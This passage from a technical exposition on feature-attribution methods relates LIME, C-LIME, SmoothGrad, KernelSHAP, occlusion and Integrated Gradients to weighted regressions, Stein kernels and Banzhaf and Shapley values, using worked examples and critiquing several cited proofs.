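| Gaussian | 3σ² | 3σ² | 1 everywhere |
| Uniform | 3σ² | 1.8σ² | 1.5 − t²/(2σ²) |
| Laplace | 3σ² | 6σ² | 0.5 + 0.71·\|t\|/σ |

Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The last column gives the reason for the differences. A least-squares slope is always a weighted average of derivatives, but its weights match the noise density only when the noise is Gaussian.

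To derive the weights, write f(z) as its value at some low starting point plus the integral of f′(t) over all t between that point and z. In this integral, f′(t) contributes only when z ≥ t. Taking the covariance with z and dividing by the variance gives

w = ∫ ω(t) f′(t) dt, where ω(t) = Cov(1[z ≥ t], z) / Var(z)

and 1[z ≥ t] equals 1 when z ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Economists use this result to interpret linear regressions on nonlinear data. It goes back to Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, who was concerned that the spending habits of high earners would dominate regressions of consumption on income. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, prove it under much weaker conditions than earlier work, and allow unbounded noise and functions with kinks. They also require absolute continuity.

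The weights are never negative, add up to one, peak at the mean of z and fall to zero at the extremes. So if f never decreases as z increases, the coefficient on z cannot be negative, whatever the noise. The weights depend only on the noise, so someone designing a LIME variant can calculate them before running the model.

Uniform noise gives more weight to derivatives near x than plain averaging does, while Laplace noise does the opposite. The slope of t³ is steepest far from zero, so uniform noise underestimates its average and Laplace noise overestimates it. For the step function at zero, the order reverses because the whole change in f happens at the centre. The fitted slopes are 0.43/σ under uniform noise, 0.40/σ under Gaussian noise and 0.35/σ under Laplace noise.

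Yitzhaki also gives a finite-sample version, in which the fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring sample points. A jump in f affects this fitted slope but not the gradients at the samples, because the line between the two samples on either side of the jump is steep even though f is flat at both.

Probabilists call the ratio in the table's last column, multiplied by σ², the Stein kernel. Ernst, Reinert and Swan (2018) point out in *Stein-type covariance identities* that only the Gaussian has a constant Stein kernel. Among continuous noise distributions for a single feature, only Gaussian noise therefore makes C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree for every smooth f. The same holds for several features. If the methods agree for every smooth f, they agree for smooth functions of any single weighted sum of the features. Every weighted sum of the noise must then be Gaussian,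 so the noise is jointly Gaussian.

*On existence and uniqueness of univariate Stein kernels* (2025) proves that a distribution on the line has a Stein kernel only if its density is positive throughout its range. Masks therefore have none, because each entry takes only the values 0 and 1. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller extend the weighted average to this case by interpolating linearly across each gap between possible values. For a mask, the "derivative" is then the output with the feature minus the output without it.

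### Noise that links the features

When the noise is independent across features, the weighted-average rule applies to each coefficient separately. Dependent noise that is not Gaussian can cause a more serious error, because the coefficient of one feature can include the effect of another. *Stein's density method for multivariate continuous distributions* (2021) gives the general form, in which the Stein kernel becomes a matrix that can mix the partial derivatives. For Gaussian noise, this matrix equals Σ at every point, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ undoes the mixing exactly.

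For example, let z₂ be standard Gaussian noise and let z₁ = z₂² − 1 + η, where η is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 2. The two features are uncorrelated, but z₁ tends to be large when z₂ is far from zero. The model f = z₂² ignores z₁, but the regression gives z₁ a coefficient of 0.5 and z₂ a coefficient of 0. SmoothGrad correctly gives z₁ a coefficient of 0. Noise that imitates real data can have this kind of curved dependence. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller find the same problem in regressions with control variables, where the weights are sure to be positive only if the controls cannot predict, even nonlinearly, what remains of the variable after a linear adjustment for them.

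A more flexible surrogate isn't automatically safer. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller add a squared term to the regression under standard Gaussian noise and show that the fitted curve has slope E[f′(z)] + t·E[f″(z)] at the point t. At the explained point, x = 0, this slope equals the ordinary C-LIME coefficient, but away from x it can have the wrong sign. For example, f(t) = −e⁻ᵗ always increases, yet the fitted curve slopes downwards for every t above 1.

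### Agreement in practice

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on three classification tasks. For the first, they generated 1,000 points in two overlapping clusters. The second was to predict whether each of 10,503 Polish companies went bankrupt, using 15 financial measures. The third was to predict whether each of 12,330 online shopping sessions ended in a purchase, using 11 features. For each task they trained a small neural network with ten units per hidden layer. The networks classified between 96.3% and 99.8% of the test examples correctly.

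They then explained every test example with both methods at σ = 1 and added up the absolute differences between the coefficients. The average difference shrank as the number of perturbations grew, and they judged the methods equivalent from about 100 perturbations on all three datasets, far fewer than their theoretical bounds require.

These experiments support the theorem where its conditions hold. The networks used ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, so their outputs have no jumps. The experiments used only Gaussian noise and did not test tree models or images, so they could not have revealed the failures described above.

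On the bankruptcy data, the two methods agreed sooner when the noise was smaller. A smooth network is closer to linear over a smaller neighbourhood, so its gradient varies less and a linear surrogate fits better. The sample bound for C-LIME predicts the opposite for very small σ, a discrepancy that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to their worst-case analysis. The methods also took longer to agree on a less accurate network, trained for 16 passes through the data instead of 60, with 86% accuracy instead of 96%.

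SmoothGrad converged with fewer perturbations than C-LIME. One reason is that each gradient contains a slope for every feature, while each run of the model in C-LIME gives a single number. With d features, the regression needs at least d + 1 samples for a unique solution. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so treating each one as a feature in C-LIME would take more than 150,000 runs of the model.

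SmoothGrad's advantage disappears when the model has very steep sections. Consider f(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ᵗ) at x = 0, with σ = 1. This function is continuous, so the theorem applies, and both methods converge to 0.40. But almost all of its rise is within 0.005 of zero. In about two thirds of runs with 100 perturbations, no noisy copy lands there, and SmoothGrad gives a value close to 0. In the other runs it can give 2 or more. Its standard error is about 0.8, compared with 0.03 for the regression. SmoothGrad can therefore give inaccurate estimates at any practical sample size for a network that behaves almost like a step function, even though its population explanation is correct.

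### How far the explanation moves when the input moves

Agarwal and colleagues also use the equivalence to prove that both methods are robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. They state that if the length of the gradient of f never exceeds G and the noise is N(0, σ²I), moving the input by a distance δ changes the population explanation by at most Gδ/(2σ). The bound does not depend directly on the number of features. It is looser for steeper models and smaller noise levels.

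The constant in this bound is too small. For example, the function f(t) = G|t| has slope −G to the left of zero and G to the right. SmoothGrad at x is G times the difference between the probability that a noisy copy of x is positive and the probability that it is negative. At x = 0, this difference changes at a rate of about 0.80/σ. With G = σ = 1, moving x from 0 to 0.1 changes the explanation by 0.080, but the bound allows only 0.05. Rounding off the corner at zero would make f differentiable everywhere and barely change these numbers.

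The error is a missing factor of 2 in the proof. The explanations at two inputs are averages of the same gradient over two overlapping Gaussians with densities p and q, so they differ by at most G times ∫|p − q|. Agarwal and colleagues treat this integral as the total variation distance between the Gaussians, but it is twice that distance. With the factor restored, their method gives a bound of Gδ/σ. Using the exact total variation distance between two Gaussians tightens the bound to √(2/π)·Gδ/σ (about 0.80Gδ/σ). The example of G|t| shows that no smaller constant works in general. The theorem's qualitative conclusion still holds.

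The robustness experiment compared the explanation of each test input with those of ten neighbours, made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature, and recorded the largest change. The average largest change fell towards zero as the number of perturbations grew. SmoothGrad came closer to zero than C-LIME and levelled off at about 200 perturbations. The theorem limits the change in the population explanation but does not force it to zero, so the low values also reflect how little the smoothed gradients of these small networks vary over such short distances.

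For C-LIME, a similar bound holds without any limit on the gradient. If f outputs a probability, each second derivative of the smoothed model is an average of f's output, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplied by a fixed function of the noise. Bounding this average shows that moving the input by δ changes the C-LIME coefficients by at most 0.48δ/σ². The bound covers tree models and other functions with jumps, but halving the noise level σ makes it four times as large.

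## Which known methods come from switching features on and off?

A coefficient fitted to masks combines the changes in the model's output when a feature goes from replaced to kept. It cannot average slopes the way C-LIME does, because a mask has no values between 0 and 1. Game theorists have averaged changes in output like these since the 1950s to measure how much each player contributes to a team. Two of their measures, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, are solutions of LIME regressions. So are the scores from occlusion, a simple explanation method that removes one feature and records how far the output falls.

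A small model with four features shows how they differ:

f(z) = z₁ + z₂z₃z₄.

An image classifier's score might rise by 1 if segment 1 is present, and by another 1 if segments 2, 3 and 4, which together form an object, are all present. The score is then 0 on the empty mask and 2 on the full mask. Segment 1 always adds 1, but the methods differ in how much credit they give segments 2, 3 and 4.

### From weights to coin flips

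Suppose we draw masks uniformly from all 2ᵈ possibilities and give each the weight exp(−removed/τ²), where "removed" is the number of removed features. Each removed feature multiplies the weight by exp(−1/τ²), and each kept feature multiplies it by 1. Once we absorb the weights into the distribution, the probability of a mask is therefore proportional to a product with one factor per feature. Dividing each factor by 1 + exp(−1/τ²) turns it into a probability. The masks are then independent coin flips that keep each feature with probability

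p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/τ²)).

Tan and colleagues call LIME with this distribution GLIME-Binomial, since the number of kept features follows a binomial distribution. A width of 5 gives p = 0.51, a width of 1 gives 0.73 and a width of 0.5 gives 0.98. At a width of 0.25, p is only about one ten-millionth below 1, so with 72 segments only about one mask in 120,000 removes anything. A sample of 1,000 masks will almost certainly produce 1,000 copies of the original image, from which a regression cannot estimate any segment's effect.

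One passage of the GLIME paper has the square of the number of removed features in the exponent, but the paper's definition of LIME and its derivation of GLIME-Binomial both use the number itself. The difference affects the result because the square contains a cross term for every pair of removed features, so removing one feature would make removing another less likely. With two features and τ = 1, the correct weights for removing none, one and both are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. The last is 0.37 squared, as independence requires, whereas squaring the count would make it 0.02. The slip is easy to make because the count appears in the definition as the squared length of a vector of zeros and ones, which already equals the count.

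### What a coefficient averages

If the features are independent, the intercept is free and there is no regulariser, each coefficient equals the average output with the feature present minus the average output with it absent, as derived earlier from the normal equations. In *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, Hammer and Holzman (1992) prove the same result without matrices for the case where each feature is present with probability 1/2.

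We can now pair each mask that keeps j with the mask that differs from it only in j. Let S be a set of s features that does not include j, and let f(S) be the output when exactly the features in S are present. Then

wⱼ = Σ pˢ (1 − p)ᵈ⁻¹⁻ˢ [ f(S with j) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over all such sets. Each coefficient is the average effect of adding feature j to a random selection of the others. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, define this as the weighted Banzhaf index. They also allow each feature its own probability.

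Their version gives a quick way to calculate the coefficients. Let F(p₁, …, p_d) be the average output when each feature j is present with probability pⱼ. Since F equals pⱼE[f | zⱼ = 1] + (1 − pⱼ)E[f | zⱼ = 0], its derivative with respect to pⱼ is wⱼ. The coefficients are the gradient of the average output with respect to the probabilities, much as the C-LIME coefficients are the gradient of the smoothed model. In the example, F = p₁ + p₂p₃p₄, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = p₃p₄. When all the probabilities equal p, feature 1 has a coefficient of 1 and each of the others has a coefficient of p².

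For every p strictly between 0 and 1, a feature that never changes the output therefore gets a coefficient of 0, and a feature that never lowers the output cannot get a negative coefficient. Under the LIME package's default image weights, a feature that never changes the output can get a nonzero coefficient, because the weights make the segments statistically dependent. For example, if the features are four segments and f = z₂z₃z₄, the default weights give segment 1 a coefficient of 0.02, although f does not depend on it.

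### The Banzhaf value and occlusion

As the kernel width grows, p approaches 1/2 and every set of features becomes equally likely. The coefficient is then the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting. For a committee member, it is the probability that joining a coalition of the other members turns it from losing to winning, when all such coalitions are equally likely. Hammer and Holzman mention that courts have used it in constitutional cases. In the example, feature 2 makes a difference only if features 3 and 4 are both present, which happens in one of four cases, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4.

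The regression result is much older than LIME. Hammer and Holzman trace essentially the same result to 1960s research on electrical switching circuits. They describe the fit as a global approximation because it matches the average effects over all masks. In the example, the intercept is −1/4 and the surrogate predicts 1.5 on the full mask, although f(x) is 2.

As the kernel width shrinks, p approaches 1 and nearly all the other features are present. Feature j's coefficient becomes f(all features) − f(all except j), which is occlusion. Removing any one of features 2, 3 and 4 loses the whole second point, so each of them gets a coefficient of 1. The four coefficients add up to 4, while the difference between the full and the empty mask is only 2.

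Occlusion can also give too little credit. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two segments is present and 0 otherwise, as when a photograph shows two dogs and the classifier needs only one. Each segment's coefficient is 1 − p. The Banzhaf value is 1/2 for each, but occlusion gives both 0 because removing only one segment leaves the output at 1. A narrow kernel therefore gives too much weight to features that work only together and too little to features that can replace each other.

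With fair-coin masks, exponential weights can produce any p between 1/2 and 1. If p were below 1/2, most features would be absent, and as p approaches 0, the coefficient of feature j becomes the effect of adding that feature to an empty input. Features 2, 3 and 4 would then have coefficients of 0.

Tabular LIME uses a p below 1/2. Its weights are products of one factor per column, so its coefficients are weighted Banzhaf values if f(S) is the average output when exactly the columns in S stay in x's bins. With quartiles, ten columns and the default width, the formula for tabular LIME gives p = 0.27, so a typical sample falls in x's bin on only two or three of the ten columns.

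### How much a linear surrogate leaves out

The coefficients also determine how well the surrogate fits. Marichal and Mathonet show that, for independent features, a linear surrogate explains a share of the variance of f equal to the sum of p(1 − p)wⱼ² over the features, divided by the variance of f. When p = 1/2, this share is 83% for the whole example but only 43% for z₂z₃z₄ alone, so most of the good fit comes from feature 1.

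Adding a term for each pair of features improves the fit but makes the single coefficients harder to read. Hammer and Holzman derive the best surrogate of this kind. For z₂z₃z₄ with fair coins, it is

1/8 − (z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/4 + (z₂z₃ + z₂z₄ + z₃z₄)/2.

The coefficients on the single features are now negative, although none of these features ever lowers the output of f. If features 3 and 4 are absent, adding feature 2 lowers the surrogate's prediction by 1/4. Hammer and Holzman observe that the quadratic surrogate is closer to f but loses properties that the linear one preserves.

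### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time in random order, and each gets the average amount by which their joining raises the total. The values always add up to what the full team earns minus what an empty team earns. In the example, the second point is added when the last of features 2, 3 and 4 joins. Each is the last of the three in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

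Marichal and Mathonet show that the Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf value over all p from 0 to 1. The average of p² over that range is 1/3. This relationship holds because, in a random order, the number of players who join before j is equally likely to be any value from 0 to d − 1. Coin flips give the same distribution if p is drawn uniformly once and used for every feature. If each feature instead gets its own independently drawn probability, the average is the Banzhaf value again, since p₃p₄ then averages 1/4.

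This integral averages the coefficients of many regressions. A single regression on masks pooled from every p gives 0.3 instead of 1/3 for features 2, 3 and 4, because pooling makes the features dependent.

No kernel width in GLIME-Binomial reproduces Shapley values for every model. If a model outputs 1 only when k features are all on, each of those features has a Shapley value of 1/k and a weighted Banzhaf value of pᵏ⁻¹, where p is the probability, set by the kernel width, that a feature is on. The two values are equal at p = 0.50 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.77 for ten. A model that contains products of different numbers of features would therefore need a different width for each number.

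### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee looked for weights that would make a single LIME regression return Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It gives a mask that keeps s of the d features the weight

π(s) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ),

where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. With four features, masks that keep one or three get a weight of 1/4, and masks that keep two get 1/8.

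The formula divides by zero on the empty and full masks, so their weights are infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that KernelSHAP treats these infinite weights as exact conditions. The surrogate must equal f on the empty mask, which fixes the intercept at f(none), and on the full mask, which fixes the sum of the coefficients at f(all) − f(none). KernelSHAP uses no regulariser.

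LIME's weights always favour masks close to the full input, while the Shapley weights used in KernelSHAP favour masks close to the full input and masks close to the empty input equally. With 72 segments, masks that keep or remove exactly one segment together account for about a fifth of all the finite weight. KernelSHAP is therefore less local than LIME, even though it explains a single prediction.

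To prove that this regression gives the Shapley value, let v(S) = f(S) − f(none). The regression keeps the total of all the coefficients wₖ fixed and minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, where each error is v(S) − Σwₖ and Σ runs over the features in S.

1. Moving a small amount of credit from one feature to another leaves the total unchanged. At the minimum, no such transfer can reduce the error. The weighted sum of errors over the masks that contain feature j must therefore be the same for every j.
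2. Compare this condition for two features, j and k. Masks that contain both features cancel. So do the terms for all the other features, by symmetry. There are C(d − 2, s − 1) masks of size s that contain j but not k, and their total weight is 1/d for every s from 1 to d − 1. Adding these up gives (d − 1)/d, so
 ((d − 1)/d) · wⱼ = Σ π(s) v(S) + a constant,
 where the sum runs over the sets that contain j, apart from the full set, and the constant is the same for every feature.
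3. The fixed total determines the constant. After substitution, v(S) enters wⱼ with the factor 1/(s·C(d, s)) if S contains j, and −1/((d − s)·C(d, s)) if it does not.
4. Adding j to a set of size s gives a set of size s + 1, and (s + 1)·C(d, s + 1) = (d − s)·C(d, s). The factors for these two sets are therefore equal and opposite, so the terms combine into differences:

wⱼ = Σ [ f(S with j) − f(S) ] / ( (d − s)·C(d, s) ).

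The denominator equals d·C(d − 1, s), so the formula gives each size from 0 to d − 1 a total weight of 1/d and divides it equally among the sets of that size. Random orders give the same weights, so the result is the Shapley value.

This theorem also predates its use in machine learning. Hammer and Holzman quote a weighted least-squares characterisation of the Shapley value from a 1985 report by Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee contributed the link to LIME's objective, which let the Shapley value's properties determine the weights, loss and regulariser. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis on their theorems, reformulates several of their definitions before proving the results formally.

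The regression can also estimate Shapley values more accurately than the usual method, which averages over a sample of random feature orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two on a dense decision tree over 10 features and a tree that used only 3 of 100 features. Regression with a penalty on the coefficients was much more accurate on both. In the usual method, each model output helps to estimate the values of at most two features, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next, whereas the regression uses every output to estimate all the coefficients together. The paper also found that the Shapley weights and LIME's exponential weights divide nonlinear effects quite differently among the features.

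### Why KernelSHAP needs its constraints

Tan and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as LIME with the Shapley weights and no regulariser. Neither they nor Han and colleagues mention the constraints, and both write the surrogate without an intercept. If we treat the infinite weight on the full mask as a constraint, the differences between the coefficients are still correct, but each coefficient is too large by f(none)/d. An infinite weight on the empty mask cannot correct this, because a surrogate without an intercept always predicts zero there.

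If we leave out the two masks with infinite weights, the coefficients no longer add up correctly. In the proof, the constraints these masks impose affect only the constant, which is the same for every feature, so leaving them out shifts all the coefficients by the same amount. The features keep their order, but their coefficients can change sign.

Without the Shapley weights, the constraints are not enough to produce Shapley values. Hammer and Holzman impose the same two conditions on a regression with equal weights, and each feature gets its Banzhaf value plus an equal share of the difference between the required total and the sum of the Banzhaf values. In the example, the Banzhaf values add up to 1.75, so each of the four features gets an extra 0.06. A fifth feature with no effect on the output would get 0.05, which Hammer and Holzman consider a serious drawback.

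The regressions give the following coefficients for f = z₁ + z₂z₃z₄:

| Regression | Feature 1 | Features 2, 3 and 4, each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins (Banzhaf value) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| GLIME-Binomial, τ = 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 2.60 |
| p close to 1 (occlusion) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Default image weights of the LIME package | 1.02 | 0.45 | 2.38 |
| Fair coins with both constraints | 1.06 | 0.31 | 2 |
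| Shapley weights with both constraints (KernelSHAP) | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Shapley weights, free intercept, no constraints | 0.88 | 0.21 | 1.50 |
| Shapley weights, no intercept, no constraints | 0.81 | 0.14 | 1.23 |

If the intercept is f(none), coefficients that sum to 2 make the surrogate predict f(x) exactly at x, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The surrogate can still be wrong elsewhere. For example, when only features 2 and 3 are present, KernelSHAP's surrogate predicts 2/3, but the model outputs 0.

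### One theorem for the three methods

Han and colleagues place these methods in their framework of local function approximation. Their Theorem 2 covers regressions that perturb the input by multiplying it by a mask and that use a linear surrogate and squared error. Under this theorem, the regression gives LIME if the masks follow the exponential weights, KernelSHAP if they follow the Shapley weights, and occlusion if each mask has a single 1 ("one-hot").

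The proof for LIME turns the weights into a probability distribution, as above. This step fails for KernelSHAP if the empty and full masks are included, because both have infinite weight and a probability distribution cannot have infinite weights. The definition therefore has to state the constraints at these two masks separately.

Han and colleagues get the occlusion result by changing the target. They fit the surrogate to f(x) − f(x without feature j), so the coefficient equals the occlusion score by construction, instead of fitting it to the model's output on a one-hot mask, where only one feature is present. This conflicts with their requirement that the loss be zero only when the surrogate equals f on the perturbations. In the example, their loss is zero when feature 2 has a coefficient of 1, yet f outputs 0 when only feature 2 is present. Letting p approach 1 gives occlusion without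 changing the target.

Han and colleagues tested the framework on 100 inputs for each of several models. The explanations from each of Captum's implementations were most similar to those from the corresponding regression. For a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 national statistics, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion also gave similar explanations to one another. The network was probably close to linear, since an ordinary linear regression predicted life expectancy almost as well, with a mean squared error on test data of 0.000098 against the network's 0.000082. All three methods give the same coefficients on an exactly linear model, so their agreement here may not extend to models with strong interactions.

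Covert, Lundberg and Lee group such methods by a different principle in *Explaining by removing* (2021). As Han and colleagues summarise it, many perturbation methods measure a feature's importance by how the model's behaviour changes when the feature is removed. GLIME-Binomial fits this description exactly, since its population coefficients are averages of removal effects. LIME with the default image weights fits it only approximately. In the example, removing feature 1 always lowers the output by 1, so any average of its removal effects is also 1, whereas LIME's coefficient is 1.02.

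Removal also limits what any of these methods can detect, because a mask compares only two values of each feature. Han and colleagues illustrate this with sine functions. For f(x) = sin(πx), with input 1 and reference value 0, the output is 0 whether the feature is present or not. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion therefore all give the feature a coefficient of 0, although the slope of f at the input is −π.

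## What changes when the loss is changed?

All the regressions so far choose the surrogate whose outputs are closest to the model's. Han and colleagues also use a gradient-matching loss, which compares the gradients of the two functions instead. A linear surrogate has the same gradient, w, everywhere, so this loss splits into two parts:

E[ ‖∇f(z) − w‖² ] = E[ ‖∇f(z) − m‖² ] + ‖m − w‖², where m = E[∇f(z)].

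Only the second part depends on w, and it is zero when w equals the mean gradient m. The best w is therefore m for any perturbation distribution under which the gradient has a finite mean and variance. Squared error gives the mean gradient of every smooth model only if the noise is Gaussian. The first part, the variance of the gradient, measures how far f is from linear over the perturbations.

SmoothGrad is the mean of the model's gradients at noisy copies of x. Gradient matching gives this mean exactly, even for a finite sample, because the w that minimises the loss is the average of the sampled gradients. Squared-error regression on the same sample only approximates it.

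However, gradient matching requires the model's gradients. It also leaves the intercept undetermined, because adding a constant to f doesn't change its gradient. Han and colleagues suggest using f(0) as the intercept, which is right if f is linear but can be far off otherwise. For f(t) = t² at x = 3, gradient matching with very small noise gives a slope of 6. With an intercept of f(0) = 0, the surrogate predicts 18 at x, but the model outputs 9. Making the surrogate equal f at x requires an intercept of −9.

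Han and colleagues prove that if the gradient-matching loss is zero, f and the surrogate differ only by a constant. Their proof integrates the gradient, a step that fails for a model with jumps. A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so w = 0 gives a loss of zero no matter how much the tree's output varies.

### Integrated Gradients from multiplicative noise

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called Integrated Gradients, partly to deal with models whose output levels off. Their example is f(t) = 1 − ReLU(1 − t), which rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At t = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at t = 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to x, and multiplies the average by the distance:

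IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where ∂ⱼf is the slope of f for feature j. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 1/2, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

Theorem 1 of Han and colleagues derives Integrated Gradients from gradient matching, for a baseline of zero. The perturbation is a list of multipliers ξ, one per feature. The rebuilding step multiplies each feature by its own multiplier, and the surrogate takes the multipliers as its input. By the chain rule, the derivative of the model's output with respect to ξⱼ is xⱼ · ∂ⱼf(ξ ⊙ x), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The best coefficient is the average of this derivative:

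wⱼ = xⱼ · E[ ∂ⱼf(ξ ⊙ x) ].

This equals Integrated Gradients if all the multipliers take the same random value α, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The paper never quite states this condition. Its summary table gives the multiplier as a single number, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats this. But with a single multiplier α, f(αx) has only one derivative with respect to α, Σⱼ xⱼ∂ⱼf(αx), so the regression could determine only the sum of the scores. The proof in the paper's appendix uses one multiplier per feature, as the derivation requires, but doesn't state that they must all be equal. If they vary independently, the perturbations fill the whole box between 0 and x instead of the line.

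The scores depend on whether the multipliers are equal or independent. For example, the earlier model f = x₁ + x₂x₃x₄ can be extended to inputs between 0 and 1 and explained at (1, 1, 1, 1). Equal multipliers give feature 2 a score of 1/3, the average of α², while independent multipliers give it 1/4, the average of ξ₃ξ₄. These are its Shapley and Banzhaf values, respectively, for the same reason that averaging over a shared or an independent probability gave those values earlier. Only the scores from equal multipliers satisfy completeness. They sum to 2, whereas the scores from independent multipliers sum to 1.75.

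Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley value here because this f is linear in each feature separately. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two differ. In it, f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2.

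If the multipliers are drawn between a and 1, then as a approaches 1 the scores approach those of gradient times input, an older method that gives feature j the score xⱼ∂ⱼf(x). In the four-feature example, each of these scores is 1, so the total is 4.

Squared error cannot produce Integrated Gradients from the same perturbations. When all the multipliers are equal, the features are perfectly correlated, so a regression cannot separate their effects. It determines only the sum of the coefficients, and in the example even this sum is 1.9 instead of 2. Gradient matching avoids the problem because each gradient has a separate slope for every feature.

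### Slopes and contributions

For a linear model, the explanation gives the model's weights when the perturbations are additive noise. When they are multiplicative noise or masks with a zero reference value, it gives each weight times the feature's value. Suppose a model predicts a house price, in thousands, as 3 times the area in square metres plus 20 times the number of rooms. For a house with 100 square metres and four rooms, additive noise gives 3 for area and 20 for rooms, while the other perturbations give 300 and 80, which reverses the ranking of the two features.

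Slopes depend on units, so measuring the area in square feet would reduce its slope to 0.28 but leave its contribution at 300. Contributions change with the reference value. If the reference is an average house with 90 square metres and three rooms, area contributes 30 and the number of rooms contributes 20.

Han and colleagues propose "model recovery" as a guide to choosing a method. If the surrogate could represent f, the method should return f. For linear models on continuous data, SmoothGrad, plain gradients and C-LIME do this. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input do not, because they return contributions.

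For linear models, this is a weak reason to reject a method, since dividing a contribution by the feature's value recovers the slope. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect these products of slope and feature value when they debug linear models. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, call slopes "local" and contributions "global", and argue that the two should be compared separately because they capture different things.

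The other methods pass if the surrogate takes the perturbed input ξ ⊙ x instead of ξ, which is the change Han and colleagues make to LIME. Integrated Gradients then loses its factor xⱼ, and gradient times input becomes the plain gradient. However, the change cannot work for a feature whose value is 0, because multiplying it by anything leaves it at 0. Yeh and colleagues had this problem with images of handwritten digits, whose black background pixels are all 0. They solved for the contributions directly, which is possible because the regression on masks still has a unique solution.

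Han and colleagues' comparison with Captum, described earlier, covered seven methods on two datasets, with 1,000 perturbations per explanation. The first dataset contains 2,938 records of life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization (WHO). The second, HELOC, contains 9,871 applications for home equity loans with 24 features, and the task is to predict whether the applicant avoided falling 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks.

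SmoothGrad and plain gradients gave explanations similar to each other, while those from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input resembled those from LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which also return contributions. But the experiment was a poor test of whether the multipliers must be equal, because the gradient of a nearly linear network has almost the same average over the line as over the box.

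In the second experiment, the model was a linear regression on the WHO data, so Han and colleagues could compare the explanations with its known weights. SmoothGrad and plain gradients recovered the weights, and the other five methods recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs. A logistic regression on the loan data gave similar results.

### Forcing the surrogate through f(x)

An explanation can also be judged by how well it predicts changes in the output. Yeh and colleagues define the infidelity of an explanation w as

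E[ ( Iᵀw − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ],

where I is a random change that we subtract from x. The first term is the fall in output that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual fall.

This is a squared-error regression with a constraint. Consider the surrogate g(z) = f(x) + wᵀ(z − x), which equals f at x whatever w is. At z = x − I it predicts f(x) − Iᵀw, so its error is the difference inside the outer brackets above, apart from the sign. The surrogate has no free intercept, and the normal equations therefore use second moments instead of covariances:

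w = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[ I ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ].

Yeh and colleagues write the fall in output as Iᵀ times the average gradient between x − I and x. They describe the best explanation as a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients, with the matrices IIᵀ as weights.

If the change I has mean zero, forcing the surrogate through f(x) leaves the coefficients unchanged, and Gaussian changes give SmoothGrad for a smooth model. With masks, the constraint does change the coefficients. In the four-feature example with fair coins, raising the surrogate's prediction on the full mask from 1.5 to 2 adds 0.2 to every coefficient, so feature 1 gets 1.2 and the others get 0.45. This makes the surrogate exact at x but also gives credit to irrelevant features. A fifth feature with no effect on the output would get 0.17.

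Different choices of I give different known methods. For a baseline of zero, Yeh and colleagues show the following:

| Change I | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| the whole input, every time | any w whose contributions wⱼxⱼ add up to f(x) − f(0) |
| a tiny change to one random feature | the gradient |
| removal of one random feature | wⱼxⱼ is the occlusion score |
| removal of a random set, with Shapley weights | wⱼxⱼ is the Shapley value |

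Han and colleagues had to change the target to obtain occlusion. That change isn't needed here, because *I* marks the features that are removed rather than kept. The Shapley result again needs an exact condition at the mask that removes every feature. If we leave that mask out, each contribution in the four-feature example is 0.15 too large. The corresponding condition at the full input holds automatically, since the surrogate already passes through f(x).

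Integrated Gradients satisfies the condition in the first row, but so does every other complete set of scores, because a single fixed change, like a single multiplier, determines only their total.

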